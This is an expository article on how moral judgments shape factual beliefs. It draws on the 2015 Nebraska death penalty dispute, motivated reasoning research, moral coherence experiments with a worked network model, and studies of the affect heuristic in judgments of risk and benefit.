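# How moral judgments shape factual beliefs

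## Moral judgments, factual beliefs and the two directions of influence

People who think an act is wrong also tend to think that it does harm, costs too much and fails in its purpose, while people who approve of it tend to believe the opposite. This is partly because people learn what an act does and judge it accordingly. But psychologists and economists have also collected evidence that the moral judgment can come first and shape what people believe about the facts. The relative strength of these two influences matters for how people could settle moral disagreements, and for how far anyone can trust the factual reasons people give for their moral views.

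A dispute in Nebraska in May 2015 is an example of this match. The legislature of this conservative state voted to replace the death penalty with life in prison without parole. Governor Pete Ricketts, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 26 May. The next day, senators overrode the veto by 30 votes to 19, exactly the 30 they needed, the Catholic magazine *America* reported. No Republican-controlled state had abolished the death penalty since 1973, according to JURIST's *Nebraska lawmakers override veto to abolish death penalty* (2015).

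Ricketts defended the death penalty on both moral and factual grounds. At the press conference for his veto, the governor called it important for public safety and essential for protecting law enforcement (The Huffington Post, 2015). Speaking as a Catholic, he was "confident that this aligns with Catholic catechism and that this aligns with public safety". Nebraska's three Catholic bishops interpreted Church teaching differently and backed repeal. Jason Emerson, an Episcopal priest in Omaha who started a petition against the veto, said that the penalty was expensive and deterred no crime. Colby Coash, a conservative senator, expected repeal to bring both justice and efficient government (Religion & Politics, *Conservative Support Aids Bid in Nebraska to Ban Death Penalty*, 2015). *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by the psychologists Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, opens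 with this dispute because neither side admitted to a trade-off and each thought that both morality and the evidence supported its position.

Neither camp had the evidence to support its view on deterrence. Three years earlier, a National Research Council committee had reviewed the studies and concluded, in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), that they do not show whether capital punishment lowers the homicide rate, raises it or has no effect. Cost is a separate matter, which Ricketts did not address at the press conference.

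Some Nebraskans did not fit the pattern. Shari Silberstein, who ran the campaign group Equal Justice USA, wrote in The Marshall Project's *How Nebraska Repealed the Death Penalty* (2015) that the core of the movement was people who accepted the death penalty in principle but gave up on it because they thought it had failed. Silberstein took part in the campaign and may have flattered its converts. If the description is right, these people separated the question of whether the death penalty is acceptable in principle from the question of whether it works, which others in the dispute did not. Voters reversed the repeal on 8 November 2016, after a year of public debate, according to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Death penalty attitudes shifting, research shows* (2016).

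### What counts as moral and what counts as factual

A moral judgment is a view that an act, policy or person is right, wrong, good or bad. A factual belief is a belief about how things are, and evidence could in principle show it to be true or false. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto (2018), in *What is right is right*, call them "prescriptive" and "descriptive" respectively.

In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, the economists Barron, Becker and Huck (2022) paired moral statements with factual ones. They asked Americans how much they agreed with the moral statement "It is wrong to eat animals", and how likely it was that the factual statement "Animals feel less pain than humans" was true. By definition, a factual statement only has to be checkable in principle. Another of their factual statements, that all countries benefit from the free movement of labor, would be very hard to check, but it is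 still either true or false. Similarly, executions either prevent murders or they do not, even though the National Research Council's committee could not say which. Ordinary talk often mixes moral and factual claims. When Ricketts said that repeal would tell criminals that Nebraska was soft on crime, the remark was partly a prediction about criminals and partly a reproach.

A moral judgment can rest on an act's consequences or on its inherent morality, meaning how right or wrong the act is apart from its consequences. Philosophers call the first kind of reasoning consequentialist and the second deontological. Ringel and colleagues illustrate both with capital punishment. Someone may oppose it because keeping a prisoner on death row costs more than it achieves, or because killing a human being is wrong. In their surveys, Liu and colleagues tried to measure judgments of inherent morality alone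 by asking, for instance, whether the death penalty is wrong even if it prevents violent crime.

Whether executions are right or wrong in themselves is logically independent of how they affect crime rates. A person can consistently believe that executions save lives but are still wrong, or that murderers deserve to die but killing them achieves nothing. Silberstein ascribes roughly the second position to Nebraska's conservative converts. In the surveys of Liu and colleagues, however, few people hold such mixed positions. This is odd, because if executions are wrong regardless of their consequences, their wrongness is no reason to expect bad consequences.

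### Four explanations of the match

The simplest explanation is forward influence, in which a change in factual belief causes a change in moral judgment. Barron and colleagues give the example of someone who comes to believe that animals suffer pain much as humans do, and who therefore wants everyone to stop killing and eating them. This inference needs a moral premise, that suffering is bad, because no "ought" follows from facts alone, but with that premise it is sound. The reverse inference is not, because wanting everyone to be vegetarian is not evidence about whether an injured animal feels pain. Barron and colleagues therefore treat forward influence as the only direction open to a fully rational thinker. Forward influence accounts well for people who judge the death penalty by its results. It accounts less well for answers about inherent morality, because people are told to set results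 aside when answering that question, although some may be unable or unwilling to do so.

Reverse influence occurs when a moral judgment changes a factual belief. For example, a senator who is certain that murderers deserve death comes to believe, partly for that reason, that executing them protects the public. Liu and colleagues expect people to adjust mainly their factual beliefs, because gut moral reactions are harder to change than estimates of costs and benefits. They also report that essays arguing only about whether executions are inherently moral changed readers' beliefs about deterrence.

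The match could also come from something that shapes both beliefs, most obviously party loyalty. A Nebraskan might learn from the same politicians, neighbors and news programs that the death penalty is just and that it deters crime. If this were the whole explanation, neither belief would influence the other, and a person could change one without changing the other. Ringel and colleagues count such selective contact with like-minded people and media among the causes of the gap in factual beliefs between American liberals and conservatives. But Barron and colleagues sketch a model in which people's values influence which party they prefer, and the party then influences what they believe is true. This would be an indirect form of reverse influence, so a finding that party matters does not by itself count against it.

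Liu and colleagues favor a fourth possibility, that each kind of belief shapes the other. They draw on models in which a person's beliefs, feelings and goals adjust to one another in repeated small steps until they fit together as well as they can. They call the moral version moral coherence, the tendency to bring beliefs about an act's consequences and its agents into line with the moral judgment of the act. Their account includes forward influence, which is often sensible, as when people think worse of an act on learning that it hurts someone. Evidence for one direction is therefore not evidence against the other. A correlation alone between moral and factual beliefs is consistent with all four explanations, so distinguishing them requires experiments that change one belief and measure the effect on the other.

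### How a wish can affect a belief

Of the processes that could let moral judgments influence factual beliefs, psychologists have discussed motivated cognition most. In motivated cognition, a wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. Much of the literature calls it motivated reasoning, after the standard account in Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Critics in the 1970s had argued that people in the supposed examples drew flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more likely, not because they wished to reach them. Kunda responded by explaining how a wish could affect reasoning.

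When people want only to be accurate, they think harder and use the methods they consider best. In a simulated murder trial, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify their views to others gave less undue weight to the evidence they saw first, but only if they had this expectation before seeing the evidence. In another experiment, however, people who expected to justify themselves made worse predictions because they took irrelevant details into account.

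At other times people want to reach a particular conclusion, which Kunda calls having a directional goal. They search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion and try to build a case that would persuade a neutral onlooker, rather than simply adopting it. They do not notice that their search is lopsided, so they keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, calls an "illusion of objectivity". The wish may influence only which question they ask. Someone who would like executions to deter crime asks whether they do, and since people who test an idea tend to look for cases that fit it, the supporting cases come to mind first.

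Kunda writes that people come to believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". One supporting experiment led some clear extraverts and introverts to think that extraversion was an advantage, and others to think that introversion was. Extraverts and introverts alike rated themselves as more extraverted when extraversion looked like the advantage. But what they already knew about themselves limited this effect, and the extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did.

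The best-known death penalty experiment shows both the bias and its limit. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that the penalty deterred crime and one finding that it did not. People found more fault with the methods of the study that contradicted them, such as small samples or missing controls, and they finished with more extreme attitudes. But the researchers had supplied criticisms of both studies. After reading a single study, and before seeing any criticism of it, people on both sides had moved toward its conclusion. Kunda thinks this suggests that people accept unwelcome evidence when they cannot refute it. Kunda also concedes that people's wishes may have played no part, since the contrary study may simply have looked less plausible to people who already believed the opposite.

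Later work suggests that Kunda's limit may be looser where morality is involved. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) asked people about propositions such as the existence of God, free will and the safety of genetically modified food. They measured how much evidence people thought they had for each one and how morally good they thought it was to believe it. The moral value people saw in a belief helped predict whether they held it and felt justified in holding it, even after accounting for the evidence they thought they had. In further experiments, people noticed the moral bias in their own reasoning and approved of it, so they were not under an illusion of objectivity. The findings rely on what people report about their own minds, and many people expect beliefs about some of the topics, such as God and karma, to go beyond the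 evidence. It may be harder to knowingly go beyond the evidence on a question such as murder rates.

### What remains unsettled about motivated cognition

In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) reviewed the research 35 years after Kunda and judged the basic effect robust. Researchers have found it repeatedly with different topics, materials and measures. It is much less clear what the effect consists of.

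It is unclear what triggers motivated reasoning. Kunda counted any wish about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues think the most likely trigger is a threat to a person's identity, but they also cite signs of the effect in abstract learning tasks where identity plays no part. Barron and colleagues gave some people a financial reason to distort their beliefs by letting them see that certain answers would favor donating their own money to charity, but their beliefs did not change. If this result holds generally, moral commitments can change factual beliefs even when small financial incentives do not.

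Researchers are also unsure which steps in a person's thinking go wrong. People remember welcome information somewhat better than unwelcome information, but the effect is small and varies considerably between studies. They also prefer to read things they agree with. Both patterns are hard to interpret, because a motivated person might just as easily study the other side's case in order to rebut it. The clearest evidence concerns how people evaluate information they have been given, as in the 1979 experiment. Even so, researchers do not know how much people apply different standards to unwelcome evidence and how much they just examine it for longer.

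The hardest question is whether a given bias comes from a wish. People usually already believe what they want to be true, so a study that disappoints a supporter of the death penalty will also surprise them. Either reaction would lead the supporter to think poorly of the study. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that measured separately whether people supported a policy and whether they thought it was effective. Participants rated the methods of a fictitious study, and some did so without seeing its results. Prior beliefs and wishes both contributed to the ratings. This does not fully settle the question, because people may hold the prior belief only because they wanted it to be true.

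The same difficulty affects the charge of irrationality. Some theorists think it is reasonable for people to look harder at a study that conflicts with many other things they have good reason to believe. Others think people should judge a study's quality without regard to its result. Experiments can show which rule people follow, but not which they should follow. Hutmacher and colleagues add that the first rule is only as good as the beliefs a person brings to it. If a supporter's confidence in deterrence came from a moral conviction about what murderers deserve, that confidence is a poor basis for judging new research on deterrence.

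### The error-correction thesis

According to the error-correction thesis, moral views change, and improve, largely because people correct the factual errors behind them. If the thesis is true, accurate information is the main remedy for bad moral views, and much moral disagreement should fade as people come to agree on the facts.

Emerson, the Omaha priest, reasoned in much this way about the veto. He told The Huffington Post that Ricketts had been a successful businessman who based decisions on data, and "it's shocking that he would go against the data". The surprise makes sense if the governor's moral view rested on a belief about public safety. If the belief instead rested on the moral view, disproving it would leave the moral view intact, and a person who still held that view could find some other benefit for executions to have. Reverse influence would also make the belief harder to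 correct, because people with a moral stake in the answer would be the quickest to find fault with the evidence against them. The thesis could still be partly right given Kunda's limit, since people do give up beliefs that they can no longer justify to themselves, though their moral judgments may or may not change as well.

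## Why condemned acts are also judged costly and ineffective

Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto ran the best-known studies of whether moral judgments change beliefs about consequences. They focused on moral dilemmas, in which an act that seems wrong would also do some good. In *What Dilemma?* (2013), they argue that people often remove the conflict by changing their beliefs about what the act would do. Researchers had usually assumed that people instead choose a side and live with the drawbacks.

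### From the footbridge to the death penalty

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path, killing him. Most people think the push is wrong. Liu and Ditto asked people what they expected the push to do. Those who thought it inherently immoral to sacrifice one life to save others thought the push was less likely to stop the trolley than those who found it acceptable did. They also expected the man to suffer more pain. In the usual version of the story, the push is assumed to work, so these doubts came from the participants.

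Forward influence, from factual beliefs to moral judgments, could produce the same pattern. Anyone who doubts that one body can stop a trolley has a good reason to condemn pushing someone in front of it. *Decisions in moral dilemmas* examines this influence, from how likely people think the outcomes are to the choices they make.

Liu and Ditto then turned to real policies. Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’* describes a survey of 1,567 visitors to yourmorals.org, the website of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. The survey covered two practices that conservatives tend to accept, capital punishment and the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, and two that liberals tend to accept, embryonic stem cell research and teaching teenagers about condoms. Participants rated from one to seven how wrong each practice was, and how wrong it would be even if it achieved its aims. They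 then estimated the costs and benefits of each practice.

On all four issues, people who thought a practice was more inherently wrong expected it to have fewer benefits and do more harm. For example, the more people thought that condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease, the less they believed that condoms prevent either, and the more they believed that promoting condoms encourages teenagers to have sex. Condoms do prevent pregnancy, so some participants disagreed with settled evidence. Liu and colleagues later found the same pattern for marijuana, vegetarianism, casual sex, global warming and same-sex marriage. People who thought same-sex marriage was inherently right expected it to help the economy and doubted that it would lead to legal polygamy.

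Ringel and colleagues describe the correlations in the four-policy survey as moderate to strong, which in psychology usually means about 0.3 to 0.5 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. Correlations of this size leave room for many exceptions. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 would still put about one person in three above the middle on one measure and below it on the other. Some of those mismatches would be noise, and people slightly above the middle do not necessarily see a real trade-off. Still, the correlations alone do not show that almost nobody holds a mixed view.

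The match was closer among people with stronger moral convictions, people who considered themselves well informed, and political conservatives. Visitors to a website about morality probably have stronger convictions than most people, so the pattern may be weaker in the general public. The result for self-rated knowledge is harder to reconcile with the idea that people base their moral judgments on the facts, because well-informed people should then agree about the facts more than others do. Instead, their factual beliefs followed their moral differences especially closely, though they may have learned different facts from different sources.

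The difference between conservatives and liberals was small. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, points out that Liu and Ditto themselves called it modest and found that moral judgments and factual beliefs matched across the political spectrum. Kahan thinks the research as a whole favors the view that both sides are about equally biased, and that this one result is not a strong reason to think otherwise.

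Liu and Ditto suggest that people change their factual beliefs instead of standing purely on principle because a purely principled stand is uncomfortable. People are used to thinking that the sensible choice is the one whose benefits most outweigh its drawbacks. Kahan adds that arguments about consequences are easy to slant, because they often depend on disputed evidence and guesses about how people will behave. Kahan expects careful reasoners to be especially good at slanting them, and cites a study by Kahan's own group in which people who understood more science were more divided along cultural lines.

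### Changing the moral judgment alone

Liu and Ditto tried to change only people's moral judgments, to see whether their factual beliefs would change too. They measured people's moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment before and after having them read one of two essays. One essay argued that the death penalty is inherently moral, and the other that it is inherently immoral. Neither mentioned any costs or benefits.

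Both essays changed moral judgments in the direction they argued for, and both changed factual beliefs. People who read the essay against the death penalty came to think it more likely that the state executes innocent people and less likely that executions prevent crime. Those who read the essay in favor came to see more benefits and fewer drawbacks. Wrongful executions and deterrence have little to do with each other, since the first depends on the work of police, witnesses and courts, and the second on what potential murderers expect to happen to them. Yet beliefs about both moved in the direction that supported the moral conclusion, as moral coherence predicts.

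One objection is that the essays implied facts without stating them. An argument that the state must never kill could remind a reader of prisoners whom courts cleared years after their trials. Readers might also assume that someone who makes a good moral case has the evidence on their side too. Either way, the essay would have changed factual beliefs directly rather than through moral judgment. Leaving consequences out of the essays reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because researchers cannot control what the essays bring to mind. Researchers could check for this by looking at readers whose moral judgment did not change. If their factual beliefs changed as much as everyone else's, moral judgment was probably not the cause.

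Participants may also have guessed the study's purpose. They answered the same questions before and after reading a one-sided essay, and a cooperative person might have given the answers the researchers seemed to want. Using two opposing essays does not solve this problem, because each group could still guess which way its answers were expected to shift. The objection is stronger for the moral questions than for the factual ones, because nothing in the essays pointed to wrongful convictions or crime rates. But people who had just reported a new moral view might have adjusted their factual answers to look consistent.

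The experiment is therefore good evidence that moral arguments can change factual beliefs, but somewhat weaker evidence that they do so by changing the moral judgment. Barron and colleagues instead drew people's attention to values they already held.

Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ames and Lee (2015) on how people interpret facts they have been given. All participants read the same story about a foiled terrorist plot, in which interrogators had obtained some of the useful information by coercion and some without it. People who considered harsh interrogation morally acceptable rated the coerced information as more valuable than the rest. Differences in what participants had read about this plot cannot explain the result. But Ames and Lee did not change anyone's moral view, so some participants may have accepted harsh interrogation because they already believed that it works,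 and that belief could have guided their reading.

Loyalty can have a similar effect. Lee and Holyoak (2020) found that people read ambiguous facts in a brother's favor. They may do this knowingly, out of duty, rather than by a mistake they would want to correct. In three studies, *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* found that people treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence does not support. For example, people often think they owe it to a friend accused of a crime to believe the friend is innocent. The essay readers had no such duty to anyone, so their change of mind needs a different explanation.

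### How beliefs could settle into agreement

The philosopher Paul Thagard developed some of the best-known coherence models that Liu and colleagues draw on. In such a model, each belief is a node with an activation, *a*, from −1 (firm rejection) through 0 (no view) to 1 (firm acceptance). Weighted links connect the nodes. A link's weight is positive if the two beliefs support each other and negative if they conflict. Links work in both directions, so if belief A affects belief B, B also affects A.

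The model runs in steps. At each step, a node's net input is the sum of the activations of the nodes linked to it, each multiplied by the weight of its link:

net = (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + …

The node's activation then changes as follows, where *d* is the rate of decay:

- If net is positive, the new activation is a(1 − d) + net(1 − a).
- If net is negative, the new activation is a(1 − d) + net(a + 1).

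Decay pulls every belief's activation back toward 0 unless something supports it. The terms (1 − a) and (a + 1) make changes smaller as activation nears 1 or −1, which keeps it within those limits. The steps repeat until the activations stop changing.

Three beliefs are enough to imitate the essay experiment: "the death penalty is wrong", "it deters" and "innocents are executed". Suppose the first has a link of −0.2 to "it deters" and 0.2 to "innocents are executed", and the two factual beliefs have no link to each other. Decay is 0.1, and the reader starts with no view on any of the three. The essay against the death penalty adds a constant input of 0.3 to the moral belief only.

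At the first step, the moral node rises to 0.3 and the factual nodes stay at 0. At the second, "it deters" receives −0.2 × 0.3 = −0.06 and falls to −0.06, while "innocents are executed" rises to 0.06. At the third, both factual nodes support the moral node, and its net input is 0.3 + (−0.2 × −0.06) + (0.2 × 0.06) = 0.324, slightly more than the 0.3 from the essay alone.

| Step | "The death penalty is wrong" | "It deters" | "Innocents are executed" |
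|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.68 | −0.23 | 0.23 |
| Settled | 0.85 | −0.63 | 0.63 |

The reader ends up doubting deterrence and believing in wrongful executions without receiving any information about either. If the essay's input then stops, the three beliefs weaken only a little, to 0.70, −0.58 and 0.58, because they now support one another. The reader could then sincerely cite wrongful executions as a reason for opposing the death penalty, although the opposition came first. The beliefs persist only if the links between them are strong enough. With weights below about 0.07, all three would fade back to 0.

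Because links work in both directions, the same network also produces forward influence, from facts to moral judgments. Suppose the reader sees evidence of deterrence instead of the essay, modeled as a steady input of 0.3 to "it deters". "The death penalty is wrong" then settles at −0.74, which is an ordinary inference. But "innocents are executed" also falls, to −0.60, although evidence about deterrence has no bearing on whether trials are reliable. The affect heuristic, in which one overall feeling guides judgments of both risks and benefits, would predict this second change, while ordinary forward influence would not.

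The network can also represent a mixed view. If the reader gets both the essay and the evidence of deterrence, the moral node settles at 0.75 and both factual nodes at 0.60. This reader thinks the death penalty is wrong, deters crime and kills innocent people. The evidence sustains the belief in deterrence despite the moral judgment, much as Kunda's limit would suggest. In reality, the National Research Council's committee found no such evidence in either direction, so there is little to stop a moral judgment from shaping beliefs about deterrence.

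These numbers are illustrative, and a modeler who can choose the weights can fit many results after the fact. The model is more useful for predictions that hold across a wide range of weights, such as the prediction that evidence which changes one belief will also change beliefs it does not address.

### Testing the coherence model

Holyoak and Powell (2016) applied the idea to everyday morality in a framework they call deontological coherence. In their account, people think about moral questions mainly in terms of rights and duties, not by adding up consequences, but their values and factual beliefs can both change while they are making up their minds. This goes further than the claim that factual beliefs adjust to a fixed moral reaction.

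Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024), in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*, tested several predictions adapted from Holyoak and Powell. They asked 251 people in the United Kingdom to imagine leading a developing country and to decide whether to approve a coal mine. One adviser made seven claims for the mine, and another made seven against it. Some claims concerned facts, such as how many jobs the mine would create, and others concerned values, such as whether the environment or human welfare should come first. Participants rated their agreement with each claim before and after reading the advisers' arguments. In the first round of ratings, the researchers mixed in 16 irrelevant statements to hide the connection between the claims.

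The group split almost evenly, with 118 people approving the mine and 132 refusing it. Between the two rounds, each camp's beliefs shifted toward its own decision. The reported statistics imply that people's decisions accounted for about 31% of the variation in these shifts, a large effect for psychology. Participants are less likely than in the essay experiment to have guessed the study's purpose and answered accordingly, because there was one adviser on each side and so no obvious way to please the researchers.

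A second study with 600 students at the University of Melbourne examined when the change happens. Beliefs moved apart even when students rated the claims again before being asked for a decision, so the change did not come from wanting to defend a decision they had already reported. Beliefs did not move apart among students who read about the same country without having to weigh the mine's harms against its benefits, or among those who read a history of pasta.

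The study is much less informative about whether moral judgments changed factual beliefs or the reverse, because Runagall-McNaull and colleagues did not assign anyone to approve or refuse the mine. A student could have believed the adviser's claim about jobs first and approved the mine for that reason. If students did this, the beliefs of those who approved and those who refused would move apart in the same way. The mine experiment supports the idea that beliefs shift while a judgment is forming, but the essay experiment is better evidence that a moral judgment can start the shift.

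The researchers also distinguished coherence from consistency. A person's beliefs are coherent if the person agrees to a similar degree with all the claims on one side, and consistent with a judgment if they favor it overall. Someone who weakly accepts every claim in favor of the mine has coherent beliefs that give little support to approving it. People whose beliefs were less coherent at the start found the decision harder, and those whose beliefs favored their decision more strongly at the end were more confident in it. But participants in both studies were only "somewhat" confident on average, whereas the model predicts that people will end up highly confident even when opinion is sharply divided.

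Confidence that comes from beliefs fitting together may have little to do with whether those beliefs are true. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Cao (2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgments but not more accurate. Confidence was an especially poor guide to accuracy when the facts conflicted with people's strongly moralized beliefs.

### From one person's beliefs to a political divide

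The coherence model starts from a moral judgment and does not explain why one person sees a policy as a moral matter while another sees only a practical question. Ringel and colleagues offer a broader account with three parts, which they call moralization, factualization and socialization.

An issue is moralized when people come to see it as a matter of right and wrong. Smoking, for example, went from a matter of taste to a moral issue for many Americans. Studies that followed people over time found that strong emotions about an issue predicted later moralization, and that moralization predicted stronger emotions. Politicians can encourage moralization by presenting a policy as a matter of non-negotiable values. People can also moralize their opponents, for instance by treating a disagreement about immigration policy as proof of bad motives. Moral judgments of people may also affect factual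 beliefs, such as whether someone caused or intended a harm.

Once people see an issue as moral, they find justifications for their view that look like plain facts or logic. Ringel and colleagues call this factualization. One form of it is the match Liu and Ditto found between moral judgments and expected consequences. An experiment on violent video games suggests how moralization could lead to factualization. After a news story that threatened the value of nonviolence, people who held that value were more likely to believe scientific and political claims about the games' bad effects.

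People can adjust their moral principles much as they adjust their factual beliefs. In a 2009 experiment by Uhlmann and colleagues, participants decided whether to sacrifice one man to save 100 people. Some read about sacrificing a Black man to save members of the New York Philharmonic, and others about sacrificing a White man to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice the White man, and they appealed to the principle that killing is never justified, but mainly when the man was Black. Conservatives were more even-handed. But when asked about civilian deaths in war, conservatives forgave American forces more readily than Iraqi ones, while liberals treated both alike. These results make it harder to assume that people start with a fixed judgment of an act's inherent morality and fit the facts to it, since they may have chosen the principle behind that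 judgment to suit the case.

Even people's judgments of whether an argument is logical can depend on its conclusion. Gampa and colleagues gave thousands of liberals and conservatives short arguments to check for logical errors. In one, the premises were that things that harm the economy burden job creators and that tax increases burden job creators, and the conclusion was that tax increases harm the economy. The conclusion does not follow, because something could burden job creators without harming the economy. Liberals spotted this error more often than conservatives did, but conservatives did better when an argument of the same form had a conclusion that favored welfare programs. The difference depended on how believable people found the conclusions, so it may reflect what they already believed more than what they wanted to be true.

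Socialization then surrounds people with others who share their moral views and factual beliefs. In repeated national surveys, Americans chose news that matched their views, and did so increasingly between 2000 and 2012. In the coherence model, such news would act as a steady input to factual beliefs, much as the essay did to the moral belief.

Ringel and colleagues support each part of the account with separate studies, and the order of the parts is uncertain. People could pick up a party's factual claims before they come to see the issue as moral. The media may also have less influence than the account suggests. One line of research that Ringel and colleagues cite found that partisan news neither persuaded people with firm political views nor reinforced those views. It mainly influenced people who took little interest in political news, and these are probably not the people whose moral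 and factual beliefs match most closely.

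## How one feeling drives judgments of both risk and benefit

In surveys, people tend to rate riskier things as less beneficial. They see smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the opposite. The pattern also holds for things that few people see as moral matters, such as natural gas and food preservatives, so moral coherence is unlikely to be its only cause.

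This is odd, because real risks and benefits probably tend to rise together. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, reason that a very useful activity may be dangerous or safe, but that society is likely to ban one that is both dangerous and useless. Among the activities that remain, the riskier ones should therefore tend to bring larger benefits. This conclusion rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and cigarettes are an obvious exception. Even so, the fun of roller-blading has little to do with the chance of being hit by a car, so it is not obvious why people who rate one high should rate the other low.

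Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found the pattern with two different measures and linked it to people's overall evaluation of each activity. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse. Their beliefs could still have shaped their feelings, since someone who believes that pesticides are safe and useful has good reason to like them. The pattern could also come from how people understood the questions. When asked about risk, they may have subtracted the benefits and reported the net risk.

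Finucane and colleagues proposed that the feeling comes before the judgments of risk and benefit. They called this process the affect heuristic, where affect is a quick feeling that something is good or bad. Someone asked about the risks of pesticides would consult this feeling instead of working through what they know about poisonings, and would do the same when asked about the benefits. A person who dislikes pesticides would therefore judge their risks to be high and their benefits low. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) contrasts such fast, intuitive reactions to danger with the slower use of logic and evidence.

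### Time pressure and one-sided information

If people rely on a feeling because it is quick, they should rely on it more when they are in a hurry. If the pattern instead came from working out the difference between risks and benefits, which takes time, hurrying people should not strengthen it. Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants. Some students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit.

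The inverse correlation was stronger under time pressure, but how much stronger depends on the calculation:

| Correlation between risk and benefit | Time pressure | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Across all 23 items, using average ratings | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Across 21 items for each person, then averaged | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across people for each item, then averaged | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The last row is the most informative because it compares people's opinions of the same thing. Under time pressure, students who thought alcohol riskier than others did also thought it much less beneficial (−0.71). Without time pressure, the two ratings were almost unrelated (0.07). But each group had fewer than 30 students, and the difference was statistically reliable for only five of the 23 items. The time pressure was also mild. The hurried students took about 4.4 seconds per rating and the others about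 5.5, so neither group deliberated for long.

The second experiment tested cause and effect more directly. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each and rated all three again. Depending on the group, the texts all described high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. If one feeling drives both judgments, a text about risk alone should also change judgments of benefit, and vice versa.

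The average ratings mostly changed as predicted. After students read that nuclear power has a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits. Individual students' ratings were much less consistent. The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise did not change. One shared feeling may therefore explain the general tendency, but it does not fully determine each person's answers.

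### A replication and its exception

Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with the original texts and the same three technologies. They ran one study in the United States and one in Britain, with 1,552 people in the final analysis. Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, the change in the rating a text addressed correlated with the change in the other rating at −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. These correlations are based on group averages, so individuals may have responded less consistently.

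Three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect on the judgment they did not address:

| What the text described | Predicted effect | Average change on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk rises | −0.14 |

The low-benefit texts convinced people that the technologies were less useful, but not that they were riskier. The original experiment had shown signs of the same thing, since its only two exceptions were the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives.

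This is a problem for the theory, because if one feeling governs both judgments, learning that a technology has little benefit should also make it seem riskier. It is also a problem for a coherence model in which influence is equally strong in both directions. Efendić and colleagues suggest that news of a low benefit may be too dull to change anyone's feelings. One of the low-benefit texts explained that natural gas cannot power lights or refrigerators, whereas the high-risk text on nuclear power mentioned Chernobyl and plutonium. This defense is plausible, but neither team measured how people felt about the technologies before and after reading. Without those measurements, a supporter of the theory could explain away any failed prediction by saying that the feeling must not have changed.

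Efendić and colleagues also suggest that people may know that useless technologies are rarely dangerous, since nobody would put up with a technology that was both. When people judge risk, this knowledge could offset the effect of feeling worse about a technology. If so, feelings and knowledge both contribute to judgments of risk, and the affect heuristic describes only part of the process.

The inverse relationship was stronger among American participants who reported being in a good mood. An earlier experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues had found that putting people in a bad mood strengthened the relationship. The two results may not conflict, because few participants in the replication felt bad, but it is still unclear how feelings affect the judgment.

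### Could knowledge explain the pattern?

Some of the changes might have come from sensible inferences people drew from the texts. The text on the safety of nuclear power said federal regulators work at every plant, and a reader could infer that the government would not go to this trouble for something useless. The text on its benefits said it needs no oil from distant countries, which is arguably a lower risk as well as a benefit.

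These explanations do not easily account for the largest effect. The high-risk texts lowered ratings of benefit by a full point, but learning that a technology is very dangerous should, if anything, suggest that it has large benefits, because society would otherwise have given it up.

A more serious worry is that the questions were vague. Efendić and colleagues note that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Someone who rates nuclear power as less beneficial after reading about Chernobyl may mean only that it is worse overall, without having changed their mind about how much electricity it supplies. More specific questions would reduce this problem. Liu and Ditto's death penalty surveys are less vulnerable to it because their questions were about particular outcomes.

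### Averages across people and activities

The strongest correlations between perceived risk and benefit in this literature come from averaging many people's ratings of each activity and then comparing activities. This can exaggerate how closely any one person links the two. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked Swedish adults about 64 activities. The correlation was −0.85 using the group's average ratings, but averaged only −0.50 when calculated separately for each person.

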